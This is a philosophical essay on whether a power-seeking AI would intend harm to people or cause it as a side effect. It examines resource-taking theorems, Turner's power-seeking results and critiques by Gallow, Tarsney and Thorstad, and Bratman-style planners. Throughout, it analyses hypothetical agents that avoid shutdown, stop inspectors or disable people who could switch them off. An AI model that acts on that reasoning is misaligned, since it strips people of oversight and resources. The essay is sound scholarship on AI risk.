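Russell (2014) makes a broader claim in *Of myths and moonshine*: when an objective depends on only some of the variables that a system controls, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be terrible for them. This can happen through the shared limit, since giving the town as little water as possible leaves the most for computing, or through by-products. Russell is right to say "often" rather than "always", because a variable that doesn't affect the objective even indirectly may end up at any value.

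*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* expresses doubt that the claim holds for modest goals. A factory that has to make as many widgets as possible might want to take over the world, but one that has to make 15 might just do its job. The drilling agent's goal is modest in this sense, because its utility stops rising once the plant has enough cooling. If 4 units were enough, the agent would have no reason to take the other 6.

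But the post then brings the problem back. Let *v* be the number of widgets and give the factory a utility of −(*v* − 15)². Its expected utility is

$$-\mathrm{Var}(v) - \big(\mathbb{E}[v]-15\big)^2$$

so it gains by making its output less variable even when the average is already 15. Suppose ordinary production has a standard deviation of 2, for an expected utility of −4. Buying up spare capacity and controlling its suppliers might cut the standard deviation to 0.5, for an expected utility of −0.25. A plant that needs 4 units of water could take all 10 for the same reason, as insurance against a dry year. The reserve would be a means even if the plant never drew on it.

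### More supply elsewhere

Abundant resources elsewhere protect people only if a powerful AI would use them instead of what people have, rather than in addition to it. Some writers have argued that such an AI would leave people alone because resources are so abundant, but their argument depends on this condition. Suppose the agent in the 10-unit example also has 10 units from a distant aquifer. It has 12 units for computing if it leaves the town 8, and 20 if it takes everything, so the extra supply doesn't protect the town.

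Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a general version. Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region and can extract resources there without using up more than it gets back. If those resources let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal strategy involves extracting something from that region. Under these conditions, the result holds however many resources there are elsewhere. They also show that an agent that cares somewhat about the region still extracts resources if what it gains elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose by changing the region.

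In their toy universe, each region is a string of bits. The agent can burn a bit for energy and use the energy to turn a 0 into a 1 in a region it cares about. It burns every bit, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about, provided that the other regions start with enough 0s to improve.

Christiano accepts that an AI could gain something by killing everyone, but he puts the gain at perhaps a billionth to a trillionth of its resources, so a very slight preference for human survival would outweigh it. This is compatible with the theorem, which compares these two quantities. Soares replies that making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts, is almost as hard as aligning it fully. They disagree about what AIs will value, but both could accept that a wholly indifferent AI would take what it could use.

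### Is taking the same as depriving?

On one reading, the taking is a means and the deprivation is a side effect. The outcome-fixing test supports this if the model has separate variables for the plant's water and the town's. The plant starts with 2 units of water for computing, and the town has 8. If the plant were going to have 10 units anyway, the agent would have no reason to pump. If the town were going to have none anyway, say because of a leak, the agent would still have a reason to pump, because otherwise the plant would have only 2 units. So by this test, the agent intends the plant's gain but not the town's loss.

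On the other reading, taking a scarce thing from someone just is depriving them of it. This is a case of the closeness problem. The model could include this reading as the equation *x* = 10 − *y*, where *x* is the plant's water and *y* is the town's. Guaranteeing that the town has no water would then guarantee the plant all 10 units, so the town's loss would count as intended under the test.

That equation makes a false prediction, because water that leaks away doesn't reach the plant. But the second reading is correct about any particular litre. The town's losing that litre is part of the plant's having it, not a later effect, because the plant can't hold the litre while the town drinks it. The town can still lose the litre without going thirsty, because the trucks can prevent that. So the agent can't intend to take the litre without intending that the town not have it, but it needn't intend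 that anyone go thirsty.

The gap between taking a resource and harming the people who depend on it narrows as replacements run out. If an AI takes all of the planet's sunlight, people can't replace it, and for them losing the light is nearly the same as freezing. Even then, the AI would have no reason to object if they found another way to keep warm, unless it wanted that source of heat too.

### Bodies and surroundings

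Yudkowsky's remark is about people's bodies, but most of the resources at stake are in their surroundings. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, predicts that an AI would most likely consume the Earth for resources, "wiping out humanity in the process". In this scenario, the AI uses the Earth as material, and the deaths are a side effect.

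Taking people apart for their atoms is easier to classify. It is direct agency on McMahan's definition, even if the deaths are useless to the agent, because the agent intends to do something to people that it knows will kill them. It is also opportunistic, since an AI collecting atoms does slightly better when there are people to take them from, while an AI collecting sunlight would do just as well without people.

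McMahan describes two cases with a similar contrast. In the first, a passer-by finds an accident victim who will die within a day unless someone gives first aid in the next five minutes. She is willing to help, despite a small risk of catching a fatal disease, until she sees the victim's organ donor card. Two of her friends need transplants, so she only calls an ambulance, which will keep the victim alive just long enough for surgeons to use the organs. In the second, she declines to help only because of the risk to herself. The victim dies in both cases, but McMahan sees a special objection to her conduct in the first, where she intends to use him. An AI that lets people freeze because leaving them some sunlight would hinder its goals is more like the second passer-by, except that it also causes the danger.

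Under McMahan's definition, forcing residents to hand over their water is direct agency because it involves them in the plan, but pumping the same water from the ground beneath them is not, because it acts only on an aquifer. This is an odd place to draw the line. The residents end up equally thirsty, and it is hard to believe that pumping is much easier to justify.

An AI could also get more energy from people's surroundings than from their bodies. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite estimates that an average square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living things. Burning all life on land would therefore yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight there, and human bodies are a tiny part of what would burn. An AI might still burn living things as well as collect sunlight.

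### When competitors become obstacles

An agent can want a resource without wanting to get rid of the other people who use it. Suppose the town's residents draw 3 units of water from private wells, and the water would be worth 12 to the plant. The agent can cap the wells at a cost of 2, buy the water for 4, or drive the residents away at a cost of 5.

| Plan | If the caps hold | If residents reopen the wells half the time |
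|---|---|---|
| Cap the wells | 10 | 4 |
| Buy the water | 8 | 8 |
| Drive residents away | 7 | 7 |

If the caps hold, the agent caps the wells and has no further interest in the residents. If the residents can often get their water back, capping is worth only 0.5 × 12 − 2 = 4, so the agent buys the water instead. If they also refuse to sell, the agent drives them away, and their absence becomes a means of securing the water.

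Because the townspeople can resist, trading with them and driving them away are both more attractive to the agent than simply taking the water. The agent's choice between the two depends on their costs. If driving people away cost 3 instead of 5, it would be worth 9, and the agent would do it even though the town was willing to sell. Benson-Tilsen and Soares draw the same conclusion about more powerful systems, which they expect to trade with people only while trade yields more than force.

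People can also threaten resources that they don't use. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that humanity, having built one superintelligence, could build another, and he thinks killing everyone would be easier than guarding against that. Christiano expects a very powerful AI to be able to contain people using less than a trillionth of its resources. He is more worried about a war between AIs. Getting resources a few days sooner would hardly increase the AIs' eventual total, but it could win one AI a much larger share, and an AI in that position might need whatever people have.

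## What the power-seeking theorems say about intent

Instrumental convergence is the idea that some means help with almost any final goal. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and Nick Bostrom in 2012, that these means include acquiring resources, staying in operation, preserving one's present goals and improving one's own abilities. Later writers often treat all of them as forms of power.

Some researchers have proved theorems about how often the best plan involves seeking power. They define "seeking" by where an action leads, not by why the agent takes it. The theorems therefore don't show that power is a means for most maximizers, though they would if "seeking" had its ordinary meaning.

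### Power as an average over goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known theorems. The agent moves through a *Markov decision process*, a set of states with probabilities for where each action leads. Its goal is a *reward function*, which gives every state a number. The agent follows an *optimal policy*, which collects the highest expected total reward, with the weight on reward multiplied by a fraction γ at each step into the future.

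Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state *s*, they consider many possible reward functions *R*, work out how well an optimal agent could do from *s* under each, and average the results:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here *V\*_R(s, γ)* is the highest discounted total reward the agent could expect from *s* if its reward function were *R*. Turner and colleagues subtract *R(s)*, the reward for the state the agent already occupies, because the agent cannot control it. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

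One action *seeks more power* than another if it leads to states with at least as much power on average.

### A fork with four endings

Suppose an agent can go left or right. Going left takes it to a final state, *A*, where it stays forever. Going right takes it to a junction where it can choose between three other final states, *B*, *C* and *D*. The reward in each final state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The agent knows these rewards and maximizes its long-run average reward, so rewards along the way do not matter.

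The best of *n* such rewards is *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, so *A* has a power of 1/2 and the junction has 3/4. Going right is therefore the more power-seeking choice. It is also usually the better one, because the highest reward is equally likely to be in any of the four states, and three of those states are on the right.

| Branch | Final states | Power | Chance of being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | *A* | 1/2 | 1/4 |
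| Right | *B*, *C*, *D* | 3/4 | 3/4 |

The junction's power and its chance of being best are equal only because the rewards are uniformly distributed. If each reward were the square of a uniform number, the junction would have a power of 3/5 and *A* a power of 1/3, but going right would still be best three times in four.

These reward functions assign reward only to states, not to having options. Going right is optimal for more of them because more of the final states are on the right.

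Turner and colleagues can reach a similar conclusion without assuming that rewards are random. Take any fixed set of rewards, such as 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and consider every way of assigning them to the four final states. There are 24 assignments, and the 0.9 falls on *A* in only six of them. More generally, whenever an assignment makes left better, swapping the rewards of *A* and *B* makes right better. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so left can never win more often than right:

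$$\#\{R' : \text{right is better}\}\;\ge\;\#\{R' : \text{left is better}\}$$

Here *R′* runs over all the rearrangements of a single reward function. When Turner and colleagues say that something holds for *most* reward functions, they mean most of these rearrangements. The argument requires the right branch to contain a copy of the left one, so that relabelling some states turns everything the agent can do on the left into part of what it can do on the right.

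A broader theorem covers agents that maximize their long-run average reward. If several final states are available, then for any one of them, most reward functions lead such an agent to end up elsewhere. Designers often represent shutdown as a single final state, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions. In Pac-Man, for instance, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck in the "game over" state and can no longer reach the thousands of other outcomes open to a living player. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

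The optimal action can still be the one that leads to less power. Turner and colleagues describe a choice between a state with a power of 3/4 and one with a power of 2/3. With random rewards, moving to the more powerful state is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most reward functions.

### Gaining power by accident

This definition of power-seeking depends only on the states an action leads to, not on the agent's beliefs or reasons. Suppose the drilling agent's wells reach a huge aquifer, but the plant needs only a little of the water and the agent doesn't know the rest exists. Drilling still counts as seeking power, because an agent with access to that much water could achieve many more goals than before. An agent that chose its actions by tossing a coin could also seek power in this sense.

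An agent can also know about its extra options and have no use for them. Suppose the rewards in the fork are 0.2 for *A*, 0.9 for *B*, 0.4 for *C* and 0.1 for *D*. The agent goes right to reach *B*, and would do the same if *C* and *D* were closed. By the outcome-fixing test, access to *B* is a means, and access to *C* and *D* is a side effect.

Now suppose the agent learns the rewards only after turning left or right. Until then it expects 0.5 from every final state, so left is worth 0.5. Right is worth 0.75, because the agent can then pick the best of three final states. If *C* and *D* were closed, right would also be worth only 0.5, so this agent does go right for the sake of its options.

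Both agents seek power in Turner and colleagues' sense, but only the one that doesn't yet know the rewards treats a range of options as a means. To show that power is a means, we also need to know that the agent expects to use it and that its choice depends on that expectation. This is probably true of many agents that expect to learn more or to meet unforeseen problems, just as people save money before they know what they will spend it on. But whether it is true depends on the agent's uncertainty and causal model, and we can't establish it by counting reward functions.

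An agent that knows exactly what it wants can also have a reason to protect its power. If someone is about to switch it off before it reaches *B*, stopping that person is a means to *B*. This conclusion, too, comes from the agent's goal and its model of what would get in the way. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's version of instrumental convergence needs a further account of what it is to *promote* a goal, and examines accounts based on probability and on fit.

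### How strong is the tendency?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent called Sia if her desires were a random sample of all possible desires. He distinguishes what would be valuable for her to have from what would be rational for her to pursue. For example, being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his own ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money.

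Gallow proves that Sia is equally likely to prefer either action in a one-off choice between two. When she has more options or further choices to come, he finds that she is biased towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards actions that allow more choices later. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes part of this, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

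The bias towards later choices explains the fork. In a similar example of Gallow's, each day Sia can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are four prizes, she takes the first only if she likes it best, so the chance that she waits on the first day is three in four.

Gallow doubts that this bias amounts to a drive for survival or power. He imagines that Sia can choose safety, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her and gives her the same choice again if she survives. The bias favours playing, because only playing can lead to more choices. He also points out that other people tend to force more decisions on an agent, so a future without humans might contain fewer choices. And an action can be more likely than its alternatives but still be unlikely. People who pick a number between one and a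 billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they hardly ever choose either.

Gallow treats Sia's desires about different outcomes as independent. A critic could object that an agent probably values similar outcomes similarly. Gallow replies that he chose the most natural distribution he could find, and that anyone who rejects it should explain which distribution makes power-seeking likely.

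Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in instrumental convergence. He also considers agents with random goals, but makes weaker assumptions about how the goals arise. He measures an agent's power by the range of *lotteries* (probability distributions over outcomes) it could bring about, and compares four ways one position can offer a wider range than another.

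| The more powerful position offers | A random agent is |
|---|---|
| Everything the other offers, and more | More likely to choose it |
| A wider range in every direction | Almost certain to choose it |
| Everything the other offers, and more, once we relabel outcomes | At least as likely to choose it |
| A wider range in every direction, once we relabel outcomes | More likely to choose it |

The right branch of the fork is more powerful because swapping the outcome labels *A* and *B* puts the left branch's only option among the three on the right.

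Gallow warns that some definitions make the value of power trivial. An ability that requires no sacrifice is never a disadvantage, but neither is a birthday candle that requires none. Tarsney accepts that some of his proofs are elementary, but he thinks they matter because they imply that agents may accept sacrifices and risks to reach a more powerful position. This brings power closer to being a means, since an agent that would make sacrifices for a position has a reason to get it. But the agent would make them for the best lottery the position offers, and it may have no use for the others.

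Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one outcome and gives each of the others a probability of 1/3. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and gives each of the others 1/6.

An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 prefers the position that rules out the fourth, where its expected utility is 1 instead of 5/6. If it instead values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, it prefers the position that makes the good outcome more likely, where its expected utility is 1/2 instead of 1/3. No ranking of the two positions by power predicts both choices.

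This difficulty disappears for *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No maximizer could do better in any other position, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict more about an agent with a good chance of taking control than about one that faces strong rivals. Even an agent with a good chance might not try if the attempt would require large sacrifices or if it expected to do well without taking control.

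### From seeking power to disempowering people

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems don't support the conclusion that AI is likely to disempower humanity. He distinguishes three claims about goods such as power:

- *Goal Realization*: they would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them.
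- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: such agents would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. A maximizer could likewise have a use for power and still leave people in control, if its utility function gave enough weight to them.

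As Thorstad defines Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, it would be true even if agents pursued only energy and people lost power as a side effect. So a proof of it would not show that disempowering people was a means, although Thorstad sometimes summarizes it as the claim that agents are likely to pursue human disempowerment.

He also objects that avoiding shutdown is different from disempowering humanity. An agent might avoid shutdown in order to save whales, and Turner and colleagues' theorem covers that agent as well as a dangerous one.

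To test how much depends on counting states, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If going left in the fork led to ten such states instead of one, left would be best with a probability of 10/13, or about 77 per cent. Designers could easily make agents harmless by adding such states if agents behaved this way. But if agents would notice that the states are much alike and value them similarly, the number of states is a poor guide to what they will do.

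Thorstad is more sympathetic to the view that agents would see through Dreamland. The number of states depends partly on the modeller, who can even make the two branches of a fork equally powerful by recording every past action in the description of each state.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent maximizes its own reward function, not a rearrangement of it. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A person with those values swapped would rob her, but this doesn't show that the helper could easily have turned out that way. Upbringing shapes people's values rather than simply shuffling them, and training may shape an AI's values in the same way.

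Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad (2024) replies in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that this difficulty needs an argument and can't just be assumed. Tarsney agrees that he himself has given no reason to think that real agents' goals will be anything like random. But he says Thorstad's and Gallow's arguments mainly show that convergent power-seeking lacks support, not that it is false. He adds that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

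The theorems do not establish what happens to other people's power. Turner and colleagues define power by one agent's prospects alone, so an action can count as power-seeking and still leave everyone else with as much power as before. They conjecture that agents that care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but write that they do not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" power-seeking disempowers others.

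Tarsney gives an example in which several people each have complete power over the same thing. Some friends are ordering a pizza, and each is so meek that they would accept any topping anyone suggested. Each can therefore get any topping. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't stop it.

In such a conflict, part of the power the agent seeks is that others can't stop it, much as part of the plant having a litre of water is that the town doesn't have it. If the agent seeks that power as a means, people's loss of a veto is hard to separate from the means. But their loss of food, shelter or control over their own lives can still be a side effect.

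### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

In 2020, Turner proposed that when the optimal policy for an unaligned goal is catastrophic, this tends to be because the goal gives the agent an incentive to seek power. He called this the *catastrophic convergence conjecture*. He used "catastrophe" to mean something that destroys people's ability to get what they want, such as an asteroid strike.

The conjecture assumes that if humanity keeps control over the future, its long-term ability to get what it values remains reasonably high. It also assumes that, realistically, agents have an incentive to take control from people only in order to gain power for their own goals.

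Turner allows exceptions. An agent with an "evil" goal might value harming people for its own sake, and an AI that mismanaged a power grid could trigger a nuclear war without gaining anything. He also sets aside risks that come from many people deploying AI systems at once.

Under the conjecture, then, a catastrophe unrelated to power is possible but atypical. However, a catastrophe that results from power-seeking can still be incidental, because an agent can gain power as a means to its goal and harm people as a side effect.

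| Catastrophe | Gain in power | Harm to people | Fits the conjecture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent disables everyone who could shut it down | Means | Means | Yes |
| An agent industrializes to gain resources, and the waste ruins the climate | Means | Side effect | Yes |
| An agent mismanages a power grid and triggers a war | None | Side effect | No |
| An agent has harming people as its goal | Not needed | End | No |

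If the conjecture is true, power is usually a means in catastrophic plans, but we can't infer from this how often the harm is also a means. Turner's remark that an AI wouldn't hate people, who would just be "in its way", suggests eliminative harm, but an agent's pursuit of power can also harm people who don't obstruct it.

The word "because" in Turner's proposal can also mislead. One reader compared the proposal to saying that people teleported to the moon tend to die because they have no oxygen. That is true, but oxygen alone would not keep them alive. An agent that stopped seeking power might still cause a catastrophe in another way. For example, it can deplete whatever its objective omits, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, without gaining more options.

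In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his post on the theorems, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He now thinks it is a mistake to treat a reward function as specifying a trained system's goals. In his view, rewards change the system during training, and nothing guarantees that the result will have reward as its goal. One reply is that some training methods provably approach an optimal policy in the long run, so it is still worth knowing how optimal policies behave.

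Turner's doubt matters less for the maximizers considered so far, because they have a utility function by definition. For them, the theorems describe which plans would be best under different goals. Whether the theorems also apply to a trained system depends on whether it has goals of its own and compares plans for achieving them.

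## Agents that plan with limited search

Real agents can't rank every plan open to them. They usually start from a goal, search for a way to reach it, and stop when they find one that is good enough. Such an agent searches for its means but only predicts its side effects, which suggests that the distinction between the two might belong only to agents that have to search. An ideal maximizer already knows the value of every plan and doesn't need to search, so on this view the distinction doesn't apply to it.

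Michael Bratman's theory of intention supports this idea. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) describes people as planners who decide in advance what to do and then use those plans to coordinate later actions. Bratman replies to the package-deal puzzle that people need not intend everything they decide on, and his reply depends on what these plans do.

### Three roles of an intended means

In his 1987 book, Bratman describes three roles for an intended means. The agent reasons about how to bring the means about, rules out options that conflict with it, and keeps adjusting its conduct in order to succeed.

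In Bratman's version of the two bombers, the terror bomber aims to kill children in a school, and the tactical bomber, whom Bratman calls the strategic bomber, attacks a munitions plant next door. The terror bomber has to find out when the children will be in class and which bombs will destroy the school. The strategic bomber has to study the plant, but he needs the school's timetable only if he hopes to spare the children. Suppose a colleague proposes a diversionary raid that would set off the sirens and send the children to a distant shelter. The terror bomber has to reject the raid because it would ruin his plan, but the strategic bomber can agree to it. If the children leave on the morning of the attack, only the terror bomber looks for another way to kill them.

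Bratman's more ordinary example is a man who intends to run a marathon and knows that he will wear down his sneakers. He doesn't tend to think about how to wear them down, but he does think about how to reach the track by 9 a.m. Neither result is his end, so the difference must be that only getting to the track is a means. Bratman adds that the runner may still wear down the sneakers *intentionally* without intending to, for instance if they are a family heirloom and he notices the damage as he runs.

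Planning also helps to answer Di Nucci's question about how two pilots with the same beliefs can differ in what they set out to do. Di Nucci compares their situation to a choice between two equally good options, in which an agent just picks one. For a planner, picking one is enough to create a difference, because each pilot then has different problems to solve and different options to reject, even if their beliefs and motives match. This doesn't excuse the terror bomber. Di Nucci thinks the bomber had a duty to choose the munitions plant, and that his breach of this duty explains the moral difference better than double effect does.

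### A planner that starts from its goal

In *Plans and resource-bounded practical reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned these ideas into a design for an artificial agent that has to find means to its ends and weigh competing options with limited time and computing power. The agent's existing plans reduce this work because a filter discards options that conflict with them before the agent fully evaluates those options. An override lets through a conflicting option if it looks important enough to justify reopening a plan.

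Suppose a planner of this general kind runs the computing plant. It could arrive at the wells as follows:

1. The goal is for the plant to have cooling.
2. The planner searches for actions that produce cooling and finds pumping groundwater.
3. Pumping requires wells, a pump and electricity. Whatever the plant lacks becomes a subgoal, and the planner searches for a way to achieve it.
4. The planner predicts what its chosen actions will do and checks for conflicts with the rest of the plan and with any rules it has to follow.
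5. It stops when no subgoal remains open.

The drought first appears in step 4, as a prediction. If the designers have included a rule that the town must keep its water, this prediction forces the planner to abandon the wells or repair the plan, perhaps by adding water trucks. Without such a rule, the prediction doesn't change the plan, and a planner short of time might not make the prediction at all. In either case, the planner doesn't look for ways to cause the drought, because no step in its plan depends on it.

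The result is different if the goal includes keeping the plant open and inspectors in the town might shut it. The planner then also searches for ways to stop the inspectors. If it finds that the inspectors would leave if the town had no water, cutting off the town's water becomes a subgoal.

The planner may then find that its wells will dry up the taps anyway. It doesn't have to add another action, but many planning programs would record that the plan relies on this effect and reject later steps that might undo it. The drought has become a means, even though the planner had chosen the wells for another reason.

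A goal-first planner can also have a welcome side effect, which a bare maximizer cannot. If its only goal is to cool the plant, it does not check whether the drought could be useful. The plant may earn an extra 5 from bottled water, but those sales did not affect the search that produced the plan.

However, a list of subgoals can leave out a step the plan depends on. Bratman describes a basketball player who intends to take a jump shot and knows that this requires stopping on his left foot. Because he is skilled, he can plan the shot as a whole without also intending to stop on that foot. A planner's stored routines can hide steps in the same way. Suppose one routine, "prepare the site", begins by evicting whoever lives there. The planner can use this routine as a single step, so "evict the residents" never appears among its subgoals. Anyone who checks the plan for harmful means must also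 look inside the routines.

Limited search doesn't produce subgoals by itself. An agent that generated 50 complete plans at random and chose the one with the highest score would also have limited resources, but it would have no subgoals. An agent with unlimited resources could still work backwards from a goal, although it would gain nothing by doing so. The planner's method therefore separates the pump from the drought. Limited time and computing power only explain why a designer would choose that method.

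### The dentist problem

Logicians who study intention often use the example of a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and believes that fillings always hurt. A theory of intention shouldn't imply that she intends to be in pain, but it is easy to write one that does. Suppose we represent her intentions by a set of possible worlds and say that she intends whatever is true in all of them. If the set can include only worlds she believes possible, then every world in which she gets the filling is also one in which she is in pain, so the theory implies that she intends both.

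Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, use persistence to avoid this result. Roughly, they treat an intention as a goal that the agent keeps until it believes it has achieved the goal, the goal is impossible, or the reason for it no longer holds. The pain need not be a goal of this kind. If the patient learned of a painless method, she would avoid the pain and still get the filling.

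Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, object that this solution works only if the patient stops believing that the filling will hurt. If she always believes it, the pain persists as a goal along with the filling. The drilling agent has the same problem because it always believes that its wells will dry up the town.

Rao and Georgeff's own solution is to allow intended worlds that the agent doesn't believe possible. They represent each world as a tree whose branches are the choices open to the agent. For every tree that the patient believes possible, her intentions must include some part of that tree, which keeps them realistic. But they may also include other trees, such as one in which the dentist fills the tooth painlessly. The filling then occurs in all the intended trees and the pain in only some of them. If *f* is the filling and *p* is the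 pain, the following is consistent:

$$\text{INTEND}(f)\;\wedge\;\text{BEL}\big(\text{inevitably always }(f\rightarrow p)\big)\;\wedge\;\neg\,\text{INTEND}(p)$$

The patient intends to get the filling and believes that it always brings pain, but she doesn't intend the pain. She can still use that belief in her planning. As Rao and Georgeff point out, she might decide to take a strong painkiller with her, which would make no sense if she were trying to suffer.

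This result allows for the distinction, but it doesn't establish which outcomes a particular agent intends. The logic also allows for a patient who wants the pain as a penance. To tell the two patients apart, we need to know how each one arrived at her plan or what she would do if the filling no longer caused pain.

The logic also doesn't solve the closeness problem, because Rao and Georgeff's agent intends everything that follows logically from its intentions. If it intends the plant to have a litre of water, and it follows logically that the town loses that litre, then it also intends the town's loss.

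### Choosing afresh at every step

An ideal maximizer doesn't need plans to save it from thinking. It doesn't have to work out how to cause a drought, because it has already evaluated every way of doing so. It also doesn't need to filter out options that conflict with its plans, because it can score those too. Bratman's first two roles for intention therefore seem to disappear.

van Hees and Roy (2007), in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, reach a related conclusion. For an ideal agent, they argue, intentions to act usually reduce to plans that the decision model already contains. Such a plan gives an action for every choice the agent could face while following it. The exceptions are intentions that have effects of their own, as when someone would be rewarded for intending to drink a toxin, whether or not they later drank it. They also find that ordinary intentions can still help an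 ideal agent choose between equally good plans.

The third role is harder to eliminate. Suppose the drilling agent keeps no plan and recalculates the best action at every step. It drills, but the town finds an old reservoir and still has water. The agent can drain the reservoir at a cost of 2. The table compares its options in three cases: the drought would drive out inspectors who have a 5 per cent chance of shutting the plant, the drought would have no effect on the plant, or the government would fine the plant 5 for the drought.

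| Effect of the drought on the plant | Leave the reservoir | Drain it |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the inspectors | 85 | 88 |
| None | 90 | 88 |
| Fine of 5 | 90 | 83 |

The agent drains the reservoir only in the first case. In the second it ignores the reservoir, and in the third it would accept a loss of up to 5 to keep the reservoir full. Its current utilities and causal model are enough to make it pursue a useful harm that has failed to occur, even if it doesn't remember that it once expected a drought.

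In general, let *v* be the harm's full contribution to the agent's utility. Let *Δp* be how much more likely an extra action would make the harm, and let *c* be the action's cost. If the action has no other effects that matter to the agent, it is worth taking when

$$\Delta p \times v > c$$

A harm with a *v* of 0 never meets this condition for any action that costs something.

Bratman's second role also has a partial counterpart in the maximizer. Suppose the town offers the plant 3 for some spare water, which would keep the taps running. With no inspectors, the agent accepts and its total rises from 90 to 93. If it needs the drought to remove the inspectors, accepting would lower its total to 88, so it refuses. But it would accept an offer of 7, which would bring its total to 92. Needing the drought makes the conflicting option less attractive to a maximizer without ruling it out, whereas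 a planner's filter might have discarded both offers.

Whether this amounts to intention depends on how much we require of an intention. Bratman holds that intentions, unlike desires, must be consistent with one another and with the agent's beliefs. He can reasonably want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper, knowing that he can't do both, but it would be irrational to intend both. A maximizer's utilities are more like desires, because it can rationally value two incompatible results and then choose the option with the higher total. This is a further reason to say that, on Bratman's theory, a maximizer that chooses afresh at every step has no intentions.

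Adjusting one's behaviour to produce a result also isn't sufficient for intending it. A thermostat adjusts the heating to keep a room at 20 degrees, but few people would say it literally intends to. Unlike the thermostat's, the drilling agent's adjustments depend on a model of what the drought would cause. If one way of producing the drought fails, the agent can find another it has never tried. This seems enough to count the drought as a means, which requires less than an intention in Bratman's full sense.

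However, what an agent pursues now may not explain why it chose its plan. Suppose the agent drills for cooling alone and learns a week later that the resulting drought is keeping inspectors away. It will now protect the drought, which was a side effect when it started drilling. Its present behaviour is a good guide to what will happen if the government sends water trucks, but it doesn't explain why the town lost its water.

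A planner with fixed commitments can also keep pursuing a harm after it has stopped being useful. Rao and Georgeff distinguish three kinds of commitment. A *blindly committed* agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A *single-minded* agent also gives up if it believes success is impossible, and an *open-minded* agent keeps an intention only as long as it remains a goal. Suppose a blindly committed planner intends to dry up the town in order to remove the inspectors, and then the government abolishes the inspectorate. The planner will continue until it believes the town is dry. A maximizer would stop pursuing the drought immediately, because the drought no longer adds to its expected utility.

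### Planners that compare finished plans

Many agents could fall between these extremes by using a goal to generate a few plans and then choosing the one with the highest total value. Suppose the plant's planner looks only for ways to provide cooling and finds the wells and the pipeline, which score 85 and 84.5, as in the near tie. The planner didn't look for a way to remove the inspectors, but its scores include the small risk that they would shut the plant, so it chooses the wells.

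The drought is not a subgoal of either plan, but it determines which plan the agent chooses. Someone who read only the chosen plan would classify the drought as a side effect. The outcome-fixing test, applied to the final comparison, would imply that the agent intended it. Both descriptions are accurate, but they apply to different stages of the agent's reasoning.

If the drought fails to occur, this planner may do nothing about it. The plant has its cooling, so no subgoal is open to prompt another search. Like Kamm's party host, the planner acted because of an effect it was not prepared to pursue. A bare maximizer would drain the reservoir if the disutility of doing so were less than 0.5. The hybrid planner would drain it only if it generated that option, which is more likely if it keeps trying small additions to its plan and scoring the results.

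The order of the search matters too. If the planner had already committed to the pipeline, its filter could discard the wells before it calculated their advantage of 0.5. Commitment would then make the planner less likely to choose harm for a small benefit, as quantilizing does, but without a quantilizer's guarantee. But a planner that had already committed to the wells could overlook a slightly better harmless plan for the same reason. A subsidy large enough to make a maximizer switch to the pipeline might be too small to trigger the planner's override.

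Comparing whole plans may be too demanding for a limited agent. *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents* argues that agents should choose actions by choosing plans, but that realistic agents can't aim to find the best plan. It also argues that they can't straightforwardly compare plans by their expected values. It proposes "locally global" planning, in which an agent keeps one overall plan and looks for changes that improve it.

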